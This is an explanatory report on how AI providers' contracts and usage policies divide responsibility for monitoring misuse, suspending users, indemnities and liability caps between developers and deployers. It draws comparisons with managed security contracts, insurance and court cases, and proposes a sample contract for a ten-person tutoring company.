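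The providers commit to much less. AWS says Bedrock "may use" automated abuse detection, so a customer would have trouble complaining if AWS missed abuse. The AWS Security Blog suggests deployers add their own systems to spot problem users early, but this is only advice.

| Provider | What the deployer must do | What the provider may do about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Answer for its account, and respond to reasonable questions about its use | Warn, slow down, suspend or cut off the deployer |
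| OpenAI | Answer for its end users, and suspend them on request | Suspend an end user if the deployer doesn't, or suspend the deployer |
| AWS | Answer for its end users, and suspend violators immediately | Suspend the deployer or an end user as soon as it gives notice |
| Microsoft | Detect fraudulent users, control inputs and outputs, and report abuse | Withdraw access at its sole discretion |
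| Google | Deal with abusive behaviour | Suspend or cut off a deployer that fails to do so |

Google has also monitored some customers more closely than others. In September 2025, it logged prompts for abuse monitoring only if a customer was on its standard cloud terms and did not pay by invoice. Google could therefore log the prompts of a start-up that paid by card, but not those of a corporation with an invoiced account.

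Terms for AI agents follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make the user of its agentic features responsible for setting limits and reviewing what the agent does. According to ConductAtlas, Google Cloud extended its usage restrictions in October to cover AI agents explicitly.

### Do usage policies shift responsibility onto users?

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs to its models, including the end users of other companies' products. A student who uses the tutoring app has probably never seen this policy and has no contract with Anthropic, so the deployer has to pass the rules on. ISACA recommends translating them into language users can easily understand.

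One objection is that such policies let a developer shift responsibility to people who have less power over the model. The developer writes the rules and decides when to enforce them. If a student breaks one, the deployer has already agreed to answer for the student, and the developer can point to the rule without having to show that it looked for the violation.

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) provides some support for this objection. Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct restrictions. The policies are hard to enforce, and developers rarely reveal how they enforce them. Neither the EU AI Act nor the voluntary commitments that American companies made to the White House require developers to enforce their policies. China's 2023 rules do require providers of generative AI services to act against illegal use, for instance by warning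 users or suspending their service.

Differences between developers' policies also create work for deployers. In Klyman's count, Anthropic's policy named 69 prohibited uses, OpenAI's 46 and the start-up Writer's 14. A deployer whose app switches between several developers' models has to follow all of their policies or work out which one applies to each request.

However, a usage policy gives the developer a clear contractual right to cut off the seller of a romance scam bot. Without a policy, the seller might argue that the developer had broken its promise to provide the service. It is also fair to blame a student for writing malware. The objection is therefore much stronger against a developer that uses a policy instead of monitoring than against the policy itself. A developer could largely answer it by promising in the contract to look for certain kinds of misuse and by publishing how often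 it finds them.

### Suspension and notice

OpenAI's 2025 agreement sensibly lets OpenAI first ask the deployer to suspend a bad end user, then suspend the user itself if the deployer doesn't act promptly. OpenAI must make reasonable efforts to warn the deployer before suspending the deployer itself, but can skip the warning when necessary. If OpenAI acts to stop a security emergency, it must also try to keep the suspension narrow. The agreement has since changed, but ConductAtlas reports that the January 2026 version still lets OpenAI suspend customers for breaking its policies or to prevent harm.

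Anthropic can suspend a deployer if it reasonably believes that "any User" has broken the usage policy, so one student's violation could be enough. It promises reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access after the problem is fixed, but accepts no liability for the deployer's losses from the suspension. Anthropic must give 30 days' notice to end the contract without a reason, but this offers little protection against a suspension, which can start immediately. Anthropic may respond less severely than the terms allow, and ConductAtlas notes that the November 2026 version of the usage policy added warnings to its possible responses.

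Under the service terms that AWS (2026) published in May, a customer normally has two business days after a notice to remove prohibited content, but AWS can remove illegal content without warning. According to the wording that ConductAtlas reproduces, AWS can also suspend a customer or an end user "immediately upon notice" in some circumstances, including a material breach by an end user.

The duty to warn about a stolen key falls mainly on the customer. Anthropic's customers must promptly tell it if they believe someone has compromised their account, and OpenAI's customers have the same duty. Anthropic's commercial terms don't promise that Anthropic will tell a customer if it notices the compromise first. It has done so in practice, but a customer that needs to rely on these warnings would want a written deadline for them.

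### Indemnities and liability caps

An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's costs when a third party makes a claim against it. AI providers mostly offer deployers indemnities for intellectual property claims, which do not help a deployer whose user writes malware. If a newspaper claims that a model's answer copied its article, Anthropic or OpenAI may pay for the deployer's defence and any damages. AWS offers similar, uncapped protection for output from certain AI services, according to ConductAtlas. Google Cloud lists the models its indemnity covers, which include Gemini but not Claude.

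For misuse, the customer indemnifies the developer. Anthropic's customers must cover claims against Anthropic that relate to their users' inputs or to use that breaks its policy. OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires customers to cover claims related to their apps, even if nobody broke a rule.

Suppose a student uses the tutoring app to write malware, and a hospital wins $2 million from Anthropic for the damage. Anthropic could demand the $2 million from the tutoring company. The company would have a defence to the extent that the hospital's claim arose from Anthropic's own breach of the contract or violation of law. But Anthropic doesn't promise any monitoring in the terms, so it probably wouldn't breach them just by failing to detect the student.

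It is less clear whether the indemnity applies if a thief used the company's key. A thief is arguably neither the customer nor one of its users, but Anthropic could reply that the customer is responsible for all activity under its account. A careful contract would state whether the indemnity covers stolen keys.

Anthropic and OpenAI cap their liability to a deployer at the fees it paid in the previous 12 months. AWS counts only fees for the service that caused the claim, according to ConductAtlas. A tutoring company that pays Anthropic $20,000 a year could recover at most $20,000. The caps also apply to the provider's claims against the deployer, but not to indemnities, so the company could owe the full $2 million in the hospital case.

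OpenAI's liability cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, but the law may impose one. California law, which governs the terms for most customers outside Europe, doesn't let a company limit its liability for wilful injury.

A deployer loses OpenAI's intellectual property indemnity if it or its users disabled, ignored or failed to use relevant safety features. OpenAI could similarly cover some claims brought against deployers over misuse, if they send user identifiers and answer warnings promptly.

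### Refunds in managed security contracts

Companies that sell security monitoring offer somewhat more than AI developers, because they usually promise some compensation when the service fails. Hui and colleagues surveyed the contracts of eight large providers for their 2019 paper. The usual remedy was a refund of part of the fee, often only if the client had met stated conditions. The table shows some of the terms, with the amounts for a client that pays $30,000 a month:

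| Provider | Compensation | Condition | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell SecureWorks, managed firewall | One thirtieth of the monthly charge | Client keeps the device healthy and connected | $1,000 |
| Verizon, failure to notify about a firewall problem | One day's credit | Client's contact details are accurate | About $1,000 |
| Trustwave | One day's charge | Client meets its stated obligations | About $1,000 |
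| CenturyLink | Two days' charge | Client didn't cause the failure | About $2,000 |
| BT | Up to half the monthly charge | Client didn't cause the incident | Up to $15,000 |
| IBM, premium incident prevention | An amount agreed in advance | None listed | Varies |

If this client lost $3 million in a breach, a refund of $1,000 would cover 0.03% of the loss, and BT's maximum would cover 0.5%. Even a cap of 12 months' fees, the usual limit for AI developers, would limit the claim to $360,000, or 12%. Many of these contracts resemble the threshold contracts that in theory give both sides good incentives, but those incentives depend on the provider paying the whole loss.

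Refunds still have some value because the client can usually collect one without proving how much it lost, and refunding hundreds of clients after one mistake is a noticeable cost to the provider. The conditions on refunds are also practical. Verizon requires accurate contact details, which helps avoid problems like an AWS warning going to an engineer who left last year. However, the survey covers published contracts, and a large bank may have negotiated much better terms.

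Clients that negotiate a higher liability cap may still find that it doesn't apply when the provider fails to detect a theft. Kabak's *Navigating Service Provider Liability in Managed Security Services Agreements* explains that outsourcing contracts often have one cap for ordinary service failures and a much higher one for breaches of data security duties. Suppose these caps are $1 million and $10 million. If the provider loses the client's files, the higher cap applies. If it fails to notice a thief taking files from the client's own servers, this may count as an ordinary service failure, which would limit the client's recovery to $1 million. The client may also be unable to claim for indirect losses.

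Kabak reports that clients therefore expect the higher cap to cover any data breach caused by the provider's failure to do its job. A deployer should look for the same problem, because an AI provider that fails to notice a thief using a stolen key hasn't necessarily broken its promises about data security.

### Ways to check the work

The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, shows how to put a division of duties in writing. Under the standard, a shop must record which requirements it meets itself, which its supplier meets, and which they share. The supplier must acknowledge its part in writing and help customers find out which requirements it covers. The shop must also check at least once a year that the supplier still complies.

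FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, has used a similar document called a customer responsibility matrix. It lists, for each security control, what an agency must do itself. For example, the provider might supply a log of every login, which the agency must review.

A deployer could attach such a matrix to its contract to replace a vague row like "monitoring: shared" with a list of tasks. The matrix must be contractually binding, or a provider can treat it as guidance. Someone also has to check that both companies follow it.

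Several other terms make checking easier:

- **Log access.** The deployer can download records of its own traffic, including the time and the user identifier, without paying for a premium plan.
- **Audit rights.** The deployer or an independent tester can examine the provider's monitoring. OpenAI's 2025 agreement gives customers a copy of its latest security audit once a year on request, but that audit covers its security controls and may say nothing about how much misuse its classifiers miss.
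- **Alert deadlines.** The provider must send a warning within a fixed number of hours after it confirms misuse.
- **Evidence preservation.** Each company must keep relevant records after an incident, even if it would normally delete them.

Developers need to take particular care to preserve evidence when a deployer is dishonest. Anthropic's commercial terms treat prompts and responses as the customer's confidential information, which Anthropic must destroy on request unless the law requires it to keep them. On its own, this clause would let the seller of a scam bot ask Anthropic to destroy the evidence, but Anthropic's retention rules separately allow it to keep flagged text. OpenAI's 2025 agreement is clearer because it allows OpenAI to keep abusive content after the contract ends when this is reasonably necessary to protect others.

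Terms that refer to other documents are also harder to check. ConductAtlas' *Change record CA-C-004805* (2026) reports that in September AWS replaced a sentence about sending customers' content to Anthropic for abuse detection with a reference to an opt-in described in its service documentation. ConductAtlas had counted 13 material changes to AWS's service terms in 115 days. Many will not concern AI, but a small company is unlikely to read them all.

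### Insurance

Insurance can pay when a contractor can't or won't. First-party cover pays for the insured company's own losses, such as the cost of an investigation or a week's lost sales. Liability cover pays claims that others make against the company. For a ten-person company, liability cover may be the only realistic way to pay a large claim.

Insurers also check their customers' security, sometimes only after an attack. In 2022, the American insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, a small electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack, alleging that the manufacturer had wrongly stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication to protect its systems. The two companies agreed to cancel the policy as if it had never existed. A deployer that tells its insurer it reviews every AI misuse warning should therefore make sure it reviews them all.

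It should also ask whether the policy covers AI at all. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording they can add to general liability policies to exclude claims arising from generative AI. Even without this exclusion, a policy may cover losses from a hacker breaking into the company but not from a customer using its product to defraud someone else.

### Contractors in court

Some clients have sued security and IT contractors for more than a refund. Affinity Gaming, an American casino operator, hired the security firm Trustwave in 2013 to investigate and contain a theft of payment card data. According to Affinity, Trustwave reported that it had contained the breach, but a second firm, Mandiant, later found that the intruders still had access. Affinity sued in December 2015, alleging fraud, gross negligence and breach of contract. Trustwave disputed the allegations. No court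 appears to have decided after a trial whether Trustwave did the work badly, so the case is weak evidence of how a court would enforce a contract like this.

The cleaning products company Clorox sued Cognizant, the IT contractor that ran its employee help desk, in July 2025 over a cyberattack two years earlier. Clorox alleges that the attacker phoned the help desk, pretended to be an employee and asked for new passwords, and that Cognizant's staff provided them without checking who was calling. Clorox says it lost about $380 million and accuses Cognizant of breach of contract, gross negligence and misrepresentation.

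Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help desk services, not to manage its cybersecurity, and blamed Clorox's own defences for the damage. No court had ruled on the merits by the end of 2025.

Clorox has transcripts of the calls and says it had given Cognizant a procedure for verifying callers, two advantages that most deployers would lack. If Clorox is right, a judge can compare what Cognizant's staff had to do with what they did. A tutoring company that accused a cloud platform of failing to notice that its key had been stolen would have no written procedure to cite, and the platform would hold most of the records. The platform could also make Cognizant's defence more easily than Cognizant can, by arguing that it sold access to a model and never promised to guard the company's keys.

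The dispute between Delta Air Lines and the security firm CrowdStrike is a better test of liability caps. A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed computers around the world in July 2024, and Delta says the resulting cancellations cost it more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers argued that the contract limited its liability to less than $10 million. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta pursue claims that included gross negligence, which could allow it to recover more than the cap. The decision wasn't final, and Delta still had to prove that CrowdStrike was much more than careless.

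Disputes with AI developers may produce even fewer public answers. Anthropic and OpenAI require customers to try to settle disputes informally before going to binding arbitration. Arbitration is usually private, so other deployers may never learn whether an arbitrator thought a developer should have noticed a stolen key.

### A contract for a ten-person company

Suppose that the tutoring company has ten employees, none of whom work in security. It has fine-tuned an open-weight model, a cloud platform hosts this model for $20,000 a year, and anyone can sign up to use the app. The following terms would be a reasonable way to divide the monitoring. (The deadlines and amounts are invented.)

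| Step | Owner | Deadline | Proof | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Platform | Keep text for 30 days and flagged text for a year | A weekly test request that must appear in the log | One month's fee for each week of missing logs |
| Detect | Platform | Single requests at once, patterns within a day | A test every three months with 50 known examples of misuse | Repairs within 30 days, or the company may leave with a refund of prepaid fees |
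| Review | Platform | Four hours for severe flags, two working days for others | A written reason for each decision | A new review of the past month's flags at the platform's expense |
| Respond | Platform | Pause the user or key within an hour of confirming severe misuse | Times recorded by both companies | Platform bears later usage charges and the company's direct losses, up to $250,000 |
| Notify | Platform | By phone and email within the same hour | The company's acknowledgement, and a test call every three months | Platform bears losses caused by the delay, up to the same limit |
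| Report to authorities | Company, for crimes by its users | One working day, or at once if someone is in danger | The authority's receipt | Platform may end the contract |

The platform is responsible for the record because it already handles every request. The company still has to send a user identifier with each request and keep its own registration and payment records for a year. The weekly test takes little effort and reveals a broken log before anyone needs it.

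The platform should also handle detection, because it can compare the company's traffic with that of other customers. The contract could require the platform to catch at least 40 of 50 test examples of misuse. A detector that catches 90% of such misuse would fail this test about 1% of the time, and one that catches 60% would almost never pass. The company should have an outside tester write the examples, because the platform could otherwise train its detector on them.

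This company has nobody to review flags at night, whereas a bank might review its own. The platform therefore decides after asking the company for context, and the company has one working day to answer. If a flag is severe, the platform can pause the user's access before the company answers. If the company repeatedly fails to answer or stops sending identifiers, the platform may suspend the whole app.

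The deadline for a response matters most when a thief has the company's key. If the thief starts at 8 p.m. on Friday and runs up $200 an hour until an employee notices at 9 a.m. on Monday, the bill for those 61 hours is $12,200. Under Anthropic's standard terms, for example, a customer is responsible for the fees its account incurs. Under the terms in the table, if the platform confirmed the theft at 11 p.m. on Friday, it would have to pause the key by midnight. If it didn't, the company would pay $800 for the first four hours and the platform would bear the other $11,400.

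Notification has a separate row because a pause stops the thief but doesn't prompt the company to find out how the key leaked. If the test call fails because the company gave an old number, the company should bear the losses from the delay.

The company reports crimes by its users because it knows who they are. The platform has to hand over the relevant text and preserve it while the authorities decide what to do. This row can't replace legal duties, so each company would still have to report any child abuse images it found. A refund would make little sense because failing to report a crime mostly harms other people.

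A $250,000 limit is more than 12 times the annual fee, and the platform may well refuse it. But if the platform expected a 1% chance each year of having to pay $100,000, its average cost would be $1,000 a year, which it could recover by raising the price 5%. Neither company knows the real probability, though, and that is the harder problem. Cloud platforms also rarely negotiate with customers this small, so the company would probably get these terms only if a platform offered them to everyone or a group of deployers bargained together.

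The company can take some precautions without the platform's agreement. It can set a spending limit, keep its own logs, store the key securely, replace it regularly, and ask two employees to share an emergency phone. A limit of $500 a day would have capped the thief's spending at $2,000 between Friday and Monday.

### The injured outsider

None of these remedies would compensate a pensioner who lost $60,000 to a scammer using the tutoring app to write his letters. The refunds and usage credits would go to the tutoring company. If she won a claim against one of the companies, an indemnity would only determine which of them ultimately paid. She also has no contractual right to see the logs, so she may never discover which app the scammer used.

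The liability cap in the contract wouldn't normally bind the scam victim, since she never agreed to it. She could sue for negligence and, in principle, recover her full loss. She would have to show that the company or the platform owed her a duty of care and that better monitoring would have stopped the scammer.

Outsiders can easily sue the wrong company. In March 2014, two banks sued Target and Trustwave over the theft of card data from Target's customers. The banks, which had no contract with Trustwave, alleged that it had failed to detect the intruders. Trustwave said it had never monitored Target's network, and the banks dropped the case within days. A published list of who monitored what would have let the banks check this before suing.

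Two companies can write a contract that lets outsiders enforce it, but this would expose them to claims from people who pay them nothing. They could more easily agree that the tutoring company must carry liability insurance that covers misuse by its users. The pensioner would still have to win her case, but a company with ten employees would then have the money to pay her.
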